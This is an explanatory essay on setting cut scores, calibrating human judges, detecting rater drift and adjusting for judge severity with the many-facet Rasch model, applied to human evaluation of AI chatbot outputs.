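The board also defended the method as "state of the art" because other test developers used it, according to Education Week's *NAGB Will Keep Achievement Levels* (1999). Wide use shows only that the method was popular. A better defence was that nobody had a clearly superior method, which the National Research Council itself admitted. The board had stopped using the Angoff method by 2005, partly because it didn't suit longer written answers, but *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (2021) mentions "unreasonable" results again in the 2009 science assessment.

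Some panels estimate question difficulty better than others. Eight clinical teachers in Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart's *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (2023) estimated success rates on two 90-question exams taken by 358 final-year medical students. Their average estimates correlated strongly with the rates a statistical model predicted. Kassab and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.44 between ten teachers' estimates and the questions' actual difficulty. Five language models given the same information did a little better, at 0.55. The models' average cut score was 68.9%, and the teachers' was 69.1%. But both groups had seen the students' earlier grades and used the same definition of a borderline student, so their agreement doesn't show that 69% was a sensible standard.

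A defender of the Angoff method can also argue that a cut score can't be wrong if no true one exists. This is a good answer to the complaint that a standard is too high, but not to the complaint about inconsistency. If the same judges demand more ability when the questions are hard than when they are easy, the cut score doesn't express their opinion of what is good enough. The evidence supports using Angoff estimates with care when there is no work to look at, and checking them against real results as soon as possible. When judges can read the work, they have much less reason to estimate probabilities.

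### From a borderline candidate to a borderline output

For AI, the equivalent of the borderline candidate is a *borderline output*, one that is only just good enough for a stated use. The definition has to include the use because a reply that is good enough for a nurse to edit may not be good enough to send straight to a patient.

The Angoff question then becomes: out of 100 replies that are only just safe enough to send, how many would meet this criterion? If the criteria carry different numbers of points, the panel multiplies each average estimate by the points and adds up the results:

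C = Σ_i w_i · p̄_i

where w_i is the number of points for criterion *i*. The same formula handles negative points. If misleading reassurance costs 8 points and the judges think that 5% of borderline replies contain some, it lowers the cut score by 0.4.

The tendency that Wyse found would be dangerous on a safety rubric, where even a borderline reply should meet most of the criteria nearly every time. Suppose a rubric has 12 one-point criteria and a borderline reply would meet each with a probability of 0.98. The cut score should then be about 11.8, but judges who estimated 0.85 would set it at 10.2. Only a perfect reply passes at 11.8, whereas a reply can miss one criterion and still pass at 10.2. Burr and colleagues' advice to ask what *should* happen is useful here, because a warning about chest pain is no less important when chatbots often omit it.

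Exam boards usually have few borderline candidates to study, but an AI developer can generate thousands of replies and collect as many borderline ones as the panel needs. Judges can then look at real examples instead of imagining them. These replies will be borderline for different reasons. One may mention urgent care only in the last sentence, while another mentions it at once but in language that would terrify a healthy person. If the panel has seen only the first kind, its cut score may not suit the second.

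A developer who wants to release a model needs one cut score for how good an output must be and a second for the share of outputs that must reach that standard. An exam board has no exact counterpart to the second, because a candidate who passes gets a certificate whatever their individual answers looked like, whereas each chatbot user receives an individual answer. The panel can't derive the second score from its judgments of single replies, because that score depends on how many people will use the chatbot, what its failures look like and what its users would do without it.

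### How the cost of errors moves the cut score

Suppose physicians use a 20-point rubric to grade a chatbot's replies about chest symptoms. To find a cut score with the contrasting-groups method, the developer picks 40 replies at each score from 12 to 17. A panel that doesn't know the scores decides whether each reply is safe enough to send. A *false pass* is an unsafe reply that reaches the cut score, and a *false fail* is a safe one that doesn't. The last four columns show the total harm if a false fail counts as 1 and a false pass counts as 1, 2, 3 or 9.

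| Cut score | Safe replies at this score | False passes | False fails | Equal harm | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 of 40 | 102 | 0 | 102 | 204 | 306 | 918 |
| 13 | 14 of 40 | 70 | 8 | 78 | 148 | 218 | 638 |
| 14 | 21 of 40 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 110 | 154 | 418 |
| 15 | 27 of 40 | 25 | 43 | 68 | 93 | 118 | 268 |
| 16 | 31 of 40 | 12 | 70 | 82 | 94 | 106 | 178 |
| 17 | 37 of 40 | 3 | 101 | 104 | 107 | 110 | 128 |

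The best cut score, which has the lowest total in the table, rises as false passes become more serious. It is 14 if the two errors are equally bad, 15 if a false pass is twice as bad, 16 if three times as bad and 17 if nine times as bad.

There is a shortcut. If a false pass is *k* times as bad as a false fail, replies with a given score should pass when the share that is safe is at least

k / (k + 1)

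This gives 50% for equal harm, 67% for two to one and 75% for three to one, as in Zieky and Perie, and 90% for nine to one. At a score of 17 there are 37 safe replies for every 3 unsafe ones, or about 12 to 1. If a false pass is more than about 12 times as bad as a false fail, no reply in this sample should pass. A developer in that position needs a better rubric, a safer model or a person to check the replies.

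Strict requirements also take many judgments to verify. If 37 of 40 replies are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of safe replies runs from 80% to 97%, so the panel can't be sure that a score of 17 meets the 90% requirement. A formula that Peh and colleagues use for a similar problem in testing job applicants also applies here. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies are unsafe, a panel would have to judge 299 in a row without finding an unsafe one.

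Physicians can sort the replies, but they shouldn't set the ratio alone, because it is a value judgment about how to weigh a missed heart attack against sending many healthy people to hospital. Zieky and Perie leave that judgment to policymakers, and for a chatbot it would fall to the developer or a regulator. Sorting the replies and setting the ratio should also stay separate. If the physicians reject doubtful replies because a missed heart attack would be so terrible, and the developer then raises the cut score for the same reason, the evaluation counts that harm twice.

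No cut score on a total prevents a reply from making up for a fatal error with points for empathy and clarity. Exam boards can deal with this by requiring a pass in each part separately, although Zieky and Perie warn that the least reliable part then decides who passes. Peh and colleagues put a ceiling on the result instead. A serious failure keeps it below the passing standard, however good the rest of the work is:

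final score = min(points earned, ceiling for the most serious failure)

They call an error serious only if it appears in the work or in how the person used the AI, someone can point to it, it would mislead or harm the recipient or the organisation, and a competent professional working without AI would almost never make it. Telling a woman with chest pain to wait until morning would meet all four conditions. If this rule caught most of the unsafe replies with high scores, the developer could use a lower cut score for the rest and fail fewer good replies.

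### How AI evaluations chose their thresholds

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's science benchmark, has a clear threshold for success but very little justification for it. The benchmark includes 60 open-ended research problems written by scientists who have doctorates or are working towards one. Each problem has its own 10-point rubric. GPT-5 awards the points, and an answer counts as a success if it earns at least 7. GPT-5.2 succeeded 25% of the time, which tied for the best result among the models tested.

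Wang and colleagues say they chose 7 because the scientists calibrated the problems so that 7 or 8 points would represent a successful solution. They don't explain how the scientists did this. They don't mention any exercise in which experts sorted answers into adequate and inadequate, or give a figure for how far the experts agreed about the threshold. At least two other specialists reviewed each problem, but they were checking whether it was correct and followed the guidelines. The paper also reports, without giving numbers, that the automated judge's grades did not differ meaningfully from people's. It leaves testing human scientists on the problems to future work.

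The threshold can greatly affect the results. A model that earned 6 points on every problem would have a success rate of 0%, while one that earned 7 points on a quarter of the problems and nothing on the others would score 25%, despite averaging only 1.75 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use average points or a different threshold. A Body of Work exercise would show whether 7 is reasonable. Scientists would read answers that scored from 4 to 9, without seeing the scores, and say which they would accept from a colleague. The right threshold might well differ between problems, since the three missing points could be minor details on one rubric and the central result on another.

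In its study of AI-written code, METR partly avoided the difficulty by asking maintainers to make a decision they already make at work, whether to accept a change. METR still had to choose its looser threshold, 80% of the way to being mergeable, but it also applied that threshold to changes written by humans, so readers can see how work of known quality does against it.

Thresholds matter just as much when experts test whether a model has a dangerous capability, or how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, a high score on these tests means the model may be dangerous, so the worse error is usually a score below the threshold when the danger is real. By the same arithmetic as before, if missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should raise the alarm whenever the chance of real danger is at least 10%. A developer who borrowed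 a 70% or 90% pass mark from an ordinary benchmark would be setting the wrong threshold.

A threshold can also make good agreement look worse. The specialists who graded outputs for FUSE, the framework for testing dangerous capabilities, agreed less on the verdicts than on the scores behind them. Two experts who score an output 69 and 71 nearly agree, but they reach opposite verdicts if the threshold is 70. Agreement on the verdict is what matters for such a decision, particularly for outputs near the threshold.

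For decades, educational testing has had rules for reporting how panels set cut scores. Under the 2014 edition of its professional standards, as the National Academies summarise it, testing organisations should document the reasons and procedures behind a cut score, the judges' qualifications and training, and how closely the judges agreed. They should also estimate how many candidates would get the same result if the procedure were repeated. An AI developer could provide the same information in a page or two, along with how heavily it weighted each kind of error.

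## How are judges brought to a common standard and kept there?

A panel that sets a cut score in January can use it in July only if its judges still mean the same thing by a score of 4. Exam boards face this problem every year, with thousands of essays to score and a changing pool of judges. They train judges on work that already has agreed scores, and keep testing them while they grade.

### From anchor outputs to live grading

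*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) sets out the full routine used by ETS, a large American testing organisation. It begins with anchor outputs, which are real answers that several experts have scored and agreed on. The anchors need to cover every score and the different ways of earning it. At level 3 of a scale for replies about chest pain, one anchor might be accurate but cold, and another warm but vague about when to call an ambulance. ETS also recommends including some odd cases, such as off-topic answers, so that judges know how to score them or when to pass them to someone senior.

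Judges can learn the wrong standard from an anchor whose score is doubtful. In one of its case studies, ETS flags any anchor on which fewer than 60% of judges match the agreed score. An expert then checks whether the agreed score was wrong. If the answer falls between two scores, it can still be useful in training, with an explanation attached.

New judges study the rubric alongside some of the anchors, then score other anchors and compare their scores with the agreed ones. Massachusetts hires people to score over six million school test answers. They first answer each question themselves, then discuss the rubric and the anchors, score a practice pack and discuss that too, according to the state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response/Open-Response Questions and Essays*.

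Judges then take a qualifying test on anchors they have not seen before. In Massachusetts, a scorer gets two attempts, and anyone who fails both may not score that question. ETS suggests repeating the test regularly and, in some programmes, before every session.

Short qualifying tests let in many mediocre judges. Suppose the test has ten anchors and a judge must match the agreed score on at least eight. A judge who would match 85% of anchors in the long run passes 82% of the time, but one who would match only 70% still passes 38% of the time. With two attempts, those chances rise to 97% and 62%. ETS recommends estimating how consistently a qualifying test sorts judges, as one would for a test of pupils.

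Once live grading starts, organisers mix more anchors in with the new answers without telling the judges which they are. In ETS's case studies, every 20th answer is an anchor for experienced judges who score daily, and every 10th for judges who score only once a year. Senior staff also rescore a few of the answers each judge has scored. Two judges independently score a random 5% of answers, which gives a running measure of inter-rater reliability.

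Hidden anchors can reveal a shift shared by all the judges, which double scoring misses. If all the judges become half a point stricter, they will agree with each other as well as before, but their scores for the anchors will fall below the agreed ones.

When a judge does badly on these checks, ETS retrains or removes the judge, and sometimes has other people replace the judge's scores. If many judges make the same mistake, such as confusing a 3 with a 4, the training material is more likely to be the cause. ETS then advises giving everyone new anchors that show the difference.

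A small panel needs a higher proportion of anchors than a large programme. Suppose a judge's scores typically differ from the agreed ones by 0.7 points, partly by chance. To estimate the judge's severity to within 0.25 points with 95% confidence, the organisers need about (1.96 × 0.7 / 0.25)² = 30 anchors. If one output in 20 were an anchor, the judge would have to grade 600 outputs to reach that number. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues graded 360 replies each, so adding one anchor for every ten replies would have provided enough anchors (36) and increased their work by a tenth.

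### Does training make judges more accurate?

Early training programmes tried to remove bad habits by warning judges not to give too many high scores or let one strong quality raise the scores for all the others (a halo effect). Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, reviews the experiments that discredited this approach. Bernardin and Pence (1980) randomly assigned 72 students to receive such warnings, to study examples of high, middling and low performance, or to get no training, and then had them all rate two instructors. The warnings made ratings less lenient and reduced halo effects, but they also made ratings less accurate than those of untrained students, with accuracy measured against an independent group's ratings.

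Pulakos (1984) found a similar pattern when 108 students rated recordings of managers. Students who had learned to apply a rubric to examples were the most accurate, and those who had only been warned about errors were the least. Training with a rubric and scored examples, known as *frame-of-reference training*, is now standard in essay scoring. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found in a meta-analysis of 29 studies that it greatly improves accuracy, although most of the studies were about job performance.

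A developer who tells physicians to use the whole scale, or to stop giving so many 4s, risks repeating the early mistake. If most of the replies deserve a 4, physicians who follow the instruction will spread out their scores and get more of them wrong.

Training doesn't necessarily make judges equally strict. Weigle (1998), also in Raczynski's review, had 16 judges score essays before and after a training course with group discussion. Each judge's own scoring became more consistent, but some judges were still stricter than others.

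Raczynski's own experiment tested whether the discussion is worth having. Sixty-six experienced judges were due to score a practice writing test for pupils in the US state of Georgia. Raczynski randomly assigned them to six groups of eleven, each with its own trainer. All the judges studied 18 anchor essays for each of four qualities, such as ideas and organisation, and practised on ten more. Three groups discussed these essays together. In the other three, judges worked alone and met their trainer one-to-one twice. The 62 judges who stayed then scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on each quality.

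| | Worked alone | Discussed in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas: matched the experts' score | 71% | 71% |
| Organisation: matched the experts' score | 76% | 76% |

These percentages are converted from the estimates in Raczynski's statistical model. For ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs about four percentage points either way, so a large benefit from discussion is unlikely. That interval doesn't account for any effect of the individual trainers, which six groups are too few to measure well. The experiment also had no untrained group. The judges were already experienced, so discussion might help beginners more.

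The choice of essay mattered much more than the training method. Four experts had scored every essay beforehand, and Raczynski kept only those on which at least three agreed. Among judges who worked alone, accuracy on ideas was 79% when all four experts had agreed and 63% when their scores had differed by a point. On organisation, accuracy fell more between these two kinds of essay in the discussion groups (from 83% to 66%) than among judges who worked alone (from 80% to 69%), although Raczynski had expected discussion to help most with the difficult essays. This difference only just reached statistical significance and could be due to chance.

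Less rigorous comparisons don't show a clear advantage for discussion either. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers found no clear difference in rating quality between online and face-to-face training, but online training was considerably faster (*The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*). Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007) compared two groups of eight judges and found that self-paced online training reduced differences in severity more, while group training reduced halo effects more. So discussion hasn't reliably improved agreement, even though that is what one might most expect it to improve.

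In all these experiments, accuracy means agreement with the people who scored the reference set, which is sensible when experts share a standard. But if psychiatrist A had scored the anchors for disclaimers, psychiatrist C would have failed the qualifying test until C adopted A's standard. An organisation may want this if it has decided what its chatbot should disclose.

### How AI studies calibrate their judges

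Judges in recent AI studies usually get much less calibration than this. The psychiatrists had a single 90-minute session. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three annotators new to the product attended one calibration meeting. They then graded 209 recorded conversations on eight five-point scales, with written descriptions of points 1, 3 and 5 to refer to.

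After this meeting, two of the judges' average scores for speech clarity still differed by 1.11 points (3.74 and 4.85). The largest gap for audio clarity was 1.12. Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.15 and 0.08 on every scale. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to scores bunched near the top of the scale, and argue that the panel agreed on most conversations. However, the figure they cite for this, 90.9% agreement within one point on speech clarity, compares an automated judge with the average of the three people, so it doesn't measure how often the people agreed with each other. Bunching lowers alpha, but it can't explain a gap of more than a point between two judges' averages.

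A qualifying test would probably have exposed that gap before the main grading began. For example, if all three judges had first scored the same 20 anchor conversations, a judge who averaged 3.7 would have stood out from one who averaged 4.8. The organisers could then have asked both to explain their scores and clarified the descriptions.

### How much do judges drift?

ETS defines drift as a change over time in judges' implicit standards. Quellmalz's *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (1980) uses the word only for judges' gradual departure from the agreed criteria during a session, and calls differences between sessions "scale instability". Both can distort a comparison between AI models, so "drift" here means both.

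Fatigue can look like drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They may have been making more mistakes, or they may have become quicker to suspect cancer. If they had become quicker to suspect cancer, they would also have caught more real cancers, so we would need to know the share of cancers they caught to tell which happened.

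Individual judges' standards change over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 judges through seven days of scoring writing by 8,285 primary school pupils. When the judges rescored work from the first day at the end, ten had become significantly stricter or more lenient. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated judges' severity in five successive periods of scoring for a Californian exam and found that the judges drifted towards the average. They had also planned to test whether feedback reduces drift, but suspected that contamination had spoiled the comparison with a control condition.

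Across a whole pool of judges, these movements may largely cancel out. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no significant overall trend in severity among markers of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds, even though individual markers' severity changed significantly over time. If each judge's severity drifts independently by a typical 0.3 points, the average of 100 judges moves by about 0.03 points, but the average of three, a common size for panels grading AI outputs, moves by about 0.17.

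The largest of these studies found little effect on pupils. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, used expert-scored answers to track how strict scoring was in three rounds of a test taken in several US states, from 2016 to 2018. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter for short answers in English. For English essays, it became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from the researchers' employer, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points.

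This is reassuring for pupils, but less so for AI evaluation. A pupil's total combines many questions, and people score only some of the answers, so drift in their scoring has a limited effect on the total. When an AI evaluation reports a panel's average safety score, that score is the whole result, so any drift in the panel changes it by the full amount.

Whether drift matters also depends on what the scores are for. In Park's simulations in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, changes in judges' severity barely affected how accurately the statistical models classified test takers. Changes in how well judges told good answers from bad ones mattered more. But those models estimated each judge's behaviour and adjusted for it, which a plain average of a panel's scores doesn't do.

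Staff turnover makes drift worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed judges of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual judges were inconsistent from year to year, but a group that kept its members developed a more stable standard. That standard became less stable again when many new judges joined. A developer who recruits a new panel for each model release therefore can't assume that the new panel shares the old one's standard.

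### Regrading old work

*Trend rescoring* measures drift between two rounds of grading. Organisers mix some answers from the first round, with their old scores hidden, into the new answers in the second. Any systematic difference between the old and new scores for the same answers is drift, whether the same judges changed their minds or new judges replaced them.

In ETS's case study, judges rescore 2,000 answers from the previous three years, including at least 25 from each score level. ETS compares the new average at each level with the old score and investigates any difference of more than 0.25 points. Exam boards can also use such results to correct scores. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, researchers had the first year's tests rescored to place the second year's results on the first year's scale.

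The choice of old answers can make judges appear to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose judges passed or failed 1,000 chatbot replies last year, of which 900 were in fact safe. They wrongly failed 10% of the safe replies and wrongly passed 10% of the unsafe ones, and this year's judges make both errors at the same rates.

| Last year's verdict | Replies | Really safe | Share that pass on regrading |
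|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 820 | 810 | 89% |
| Failed | 180 | 90 | 50% |

If the developer regrades 100 replies from each row, 139 of the 200 will pass, although only 100 passed last year. The panel will seem much more lenient even though its standard hasn't changed. Half of last year's failures were errors, and the developer's sample contains far more of those errors than a random sample would. Weighting each row by its true share gives a pass rate of 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82, the same as last year's.

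*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) confirms that this weighting corrects the expected result, but warns that ordinary significance tests may still be unreliable. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) recommends using answers that two judges scored in the first round. For all the answers that the first judge gave a 2, for example, it compares this year's scores with the second judge's original scores. The two sets should look alike if they have the same errors. In extensive simulations, this method detected drift well, while the usual comparison of old and new averages did not.

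The same problem affects the rule in ETS's case study. An answer that originally got a 1, the lowest score, can only get the same score or a higher one the second time. If judges repeat the 1 70% of the time and otherwise give a 2, the new average will be 1.3, and the rule will indicate drift where there is none. A developer who has no double-scored answers can avoid most of this problem by choosing old outputs at random.

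### Why AI outputs invite drift

AI outputs can improve a great deal in months, whereas pupils' essays change slowly from year to year. A physician who graded last year's chatbot may see few of its failures in this year's, and experiments on perception suggest that seeing fewer failures can by itself change what the physician counts as one.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50% to 6%. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it or offered them money for consistent answers. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

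Suppose physicians flag 90% of a chatbot's unsafe replies and 5% of its safe ones. If 20% of the replies are unsafe, the physicians flag 22% of all replies. The developer then cuts the unsafe share to 4%, which should lower the flagged share to 8.4%. But if the physicians have meanwhile broadened their idea of "unsafe" and now flag 15% of the safe replies, the flagged share falls only to 18%, which hides most of the improvement.

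Expert judges may be less susceptible, because the people in these experiments had no rubric or anchors to refer to. Organisers can also add known failures to each batch so that the judges keep seeing them, then exclude those outputs from the results. The proportion should stay the same from round to round, since changing it could cause the shift the organisers want to prevent.

People might also get used to the way AI models write, and stop noticing faults that once bothered them. The most direct evidence comes from Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers read sentences containing "rather than" from language-technology papers published in 2019 and 2026, without knowing which paper each sentence came from, and marked the uses that annoyed them. Many of the 2026 papers had probably been written with AI help.

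To check for drift, Zamaraeva and colleagues showed each reader 40 sentences from early in a batch again later on. The two readers repeated their earlier label 76% and 84% of the time, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". These checks could detect changes within a batch, but not between batches. From the main set to a later set, the share of 2026 uses that annoyed the first reader rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second reader's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

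So one reader may have become more sensitive to AI-influenced prose, as that reader also reported, and the other more tolerant. The average of their two rates rose only from about 10% to 11%. But the sets contained different sentences, which could explain some or all of the changes. To find out, the readers would have to relabel part of the main set alongside the later one. Even then, two people's annoyance at one phrase would be weak evidence about how physicians' safety standards change.

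Automated judges don't get tired, but their standard can shift overnight when a developer switches to a new model. Sayyad and colleagues had three versions of Google's Gemini grade the same 209 conversations. One of the newer versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the conversations about as well as the original but scored them much lower than people did on several scales. The solution is again to regrade old outputs before comparing scores across the switch.

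### An improvement that disappears

Suppose that in January three physicians grade 200 replies about chest symptoms from version 1 of a chatbot, and the average safety score is 3.60. In July they grade 200 replies from version 2, and the average is 3.90. The developer is about to announce a 0.30-point improvement.

But the developer had also mixed 100 randomly chosen version 1 replies into the July batch, with nothing to show which version wrote each reply.

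| | January score | July score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, the same 100 replies | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| Version 2, 200 replies | not graded | 3.90 |

The replies from version 1 haven't changed, so the physicians have become 0.28 points more lenient. The apparent gain is the sum of this drift and the real gain:

0.30 = 0.28 + 0.02

Version 2 is only 0.02 points better by July's standard. If scores within each version have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for the real gain runs from about −0.20 to 0.24, so version 2 could be somewhat better or somewhat worse. The developer could narrow the interval by regrading all 200 old replies, or by having both versions answer the same questions so differences between questions cancel out.

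Drift can also hide an improvement. If the physicians had become stricter as failures grew rare, the old replies might have averaged 3.40 in July. Version 2 would then be 0.50 points better, though the original scores showed a gain of only 0.30.

Regrading shows that a standard has changed, but some changes are improvements. If new medical guidance in April recommends that chatbots ask about a symptom that nobody used to mention, physicians ought to give the old replies lower scores in July. The comparison between versions remains fair because the physicians apply the new guidance to both. But the anchors need new agreed scores, or physicians who have kept up with the guidance will fail the hidden checks and those who haven't will pass.

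## Can a judge's strictness be separated from the quality of the output?

Some judges stay stricter than others even after training, and organisers rarely have time to have every judge grade every output. Suppose one physician grades a chatbot's replies about chest pain and another grades its replies about headaches. If the first physician's scores are lower, that physician may be stricter, or the replies about chest pain may be worse. Subtracting each physician's average from their scores would hide any real difference between the two sets of replies.

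Exam boards face the same problem with essays, and many use the *many-facet Rasch model* to estimate a judge's severity and an essay's quality together. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the judge. Linacre published the model in 1989, extending Georg Rasch's earlier model, which had only candidates and questions.

### The four terms of the model

The model predicts the odds that a judge will give an output a certain score rather than the next score down:

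ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that judge *j* gives output *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i*.

| Term | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| θ_n | Quality of the output | Higher scores from every judge |
| δ_i | Difficulty of the criterion | Lower scores on that criterion |
| α_j | Severity of the judge | Lower scores from that judge |
| τ_k | Threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k* | Fewer outputs get past that step |

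All four terms are measured in *logits*. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by *e*, or about 2.7. Only differences between the terms affect the prediction, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the judges' average severity to 0.

The four thresholds on a five-point scale needn't be evenly spaced. Moving from a 4 to a 5 may take a much bigger improvement than moving from a 3 to a 4, but an ordinary average of the scores counts both as one point.

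With a pass/fail grade there is only one threshold. If the threshold and the criterion's difficulty are both 0, the model becomes

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − α))

An output of quality 0.5 then passes with probability 0.82 under a lenient judge of severity −1, and 0.38 under a strict judge of severity +1.

| Quality of the output | Judge of severity −1 | Judge of severity 0 | Judge of severity +1 |
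|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The strict and lenient judges are always two logits apart, but the choice of judge matters most for borderline outputs. An excellent output will probably pass under either judge.

### Recovering quality when judges grade different outputs

To estimate how much stricter one judge is than another, the model uses outputs that both have graded. Suppose judges A and C both grade 100 replies. A passes 37 that C fails, C passes 5 that A fails, and they give the other 58 the same verdict. For any one reply,

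P(only A passes it) / P(only C passes it) = e^(θ − α_A) / e^(θ − α_C) = e^(α_C − α_A)

The quality of the reply, θ, cancels out, so the logarithm of the ratio of 37 to 5 estimates the difference in severity whether the replies were good or bad. The ratio is 7.4 and its natural logarithm is 2.0, so C is two logits stricter than A. With the average severity set to 0, C's severity is +1 and A's is −1.

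Now suppose A alone grades the replies of chatbot X, while C alone grades those of chatbot Y.

| | Judge | Pass rate | Log odds of passing | Severity | Estimated quality | Pass rate with an average judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | A | 82% | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Chatbot Y | C | 60% | 0.4 | +1 | 1.4 | 80% |

X has the higher pass rate, but Y has the better replies. (For simplicity, the table treats all of a chatbot's replies as equally good, whereas the full model estimates the quality of each one.)

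The correction is uncertain because it depends on the 42 shared replies on which A and C disagreed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in severity runs from 1.1 to 2.9 logits, so Y's lead over X could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.8 logits. Allowing for chance in the two pass rates would widen that range.

The adjustment can change many results. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, applies the model to a writing test in German as a foreign language. The 18 judges had trained extensively, but their severities still ranged over 4.64 logits. Two judges graded each candidate. One candidate got the two strictest judges and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The estimated average from judges of average severity was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Another candidate got two lenient judges and would have dropped from level 5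 to level 4 after adjustment. The adjustment changed the level of 53 candidates, about one in six.

### Linking the judges

The method fails if nothing connects the judges. Imagine two groups:

- Judges A and B grade replies 1 to 50.
- Judges C and D grade replies 51 to 100.

A and B pass 80% of their replies, and C and D pass 50% of theirs. At least two explanations fit equally well.

| | Replies 1 to 50, judges A and B | Replies 51 to 100, judges C and D |
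|---|---|---|
| C and D are stricter | Quality 1.4, severity 0 | Quality 1.4, severity 1.4 |
| Replies 51 to 100 are worse | Quality 1.4, severity 0 | Quality 0, severity 0 |

In both rows, quality minus severity is 1.4 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the model predicts the same pass rates. You can add any number to the quality of replies 51 to 100 and the same number to the severities of C and D without changing any prediction. More grading within each group won't separate quality from severity. Software may still report severities for all four judges, but only by adding an assumption, such as that the two groups are equally strict on average.

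To link the groups, the organisers need judges from both to grade some of the same replies, or one judge to grade replies from both sets. The link can be indirect. If judges A and B grade some of the same replies, and B and C grade others in common, the model can compare A with C. In one small design from the Council of Europe, four judges grade ten candidates. Nine candidates have one judge each and the tenth has all four, which is enough to connect everyone. Another design collects more scores but splits the judges into two separate pairs, so nobody can compare judges across pairs.

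A design with very few links is fragile, though. In the German test, one judge regraded two essays from each of the other 17 judges. Without that judge, the panel would have split into three unconnected groups. Comparisons between the groups therefore depended on that judge applying the same standard to all 34 essays.

Hidden anchor outputs can provide stronger links, because every judge grades them anyway. This approach has been used to measure hate speech in a large collection of social media comments. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that 11,143 people labelled about 50,000 comments, and that the scale was built on 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each. If there are no shared outputs, assigning outputs to judges at random is the next best option. The two groups' outputs should then be about equally good, so a large difference in scores probably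 reflects severity.

### Does the adjustment give a better ranking of AI models?

Large testing organisations have big pools of experienced judges, so a few unusual ones make little difference. AI developers often hire small, temporary panels, so they may have more to gain from the model. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) tested the model on ratings that OpenAI published in 2020. Fifteen judges had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of AI models, the human-written reference summaries, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

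Many summaries had only one judge. On 371 summaries with at least two judges, agreement measured by weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Judges 4, 10 and 12 tended to be strict, and judge 10 also avoided the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each judge their own thresholds to capture this avoidance of extreme scores.

The adjustment changed the ranking. T5, which had learned from human-written summaries, had the highest average score of any AI model. A similarly trained model came second, and a model that OpenAI had trained with a reward model came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with a reward model ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent how the models compare, although they call the analysis a proof of concept.

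Differences in severity may not explain the change. The third-placed model had already moved up to second when the analysis included no terms for judges, so some of the movement comes from how the statistical model converts scores into quality. Severity also can't reorder summaries that all have the same judge. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that most judges graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which would have cancelled much of the effect. The 6,312 ratings for 639 articles average just under ten per article, so there must have been gaps, but it isn't clear that they were large enough to reverse the ranking.

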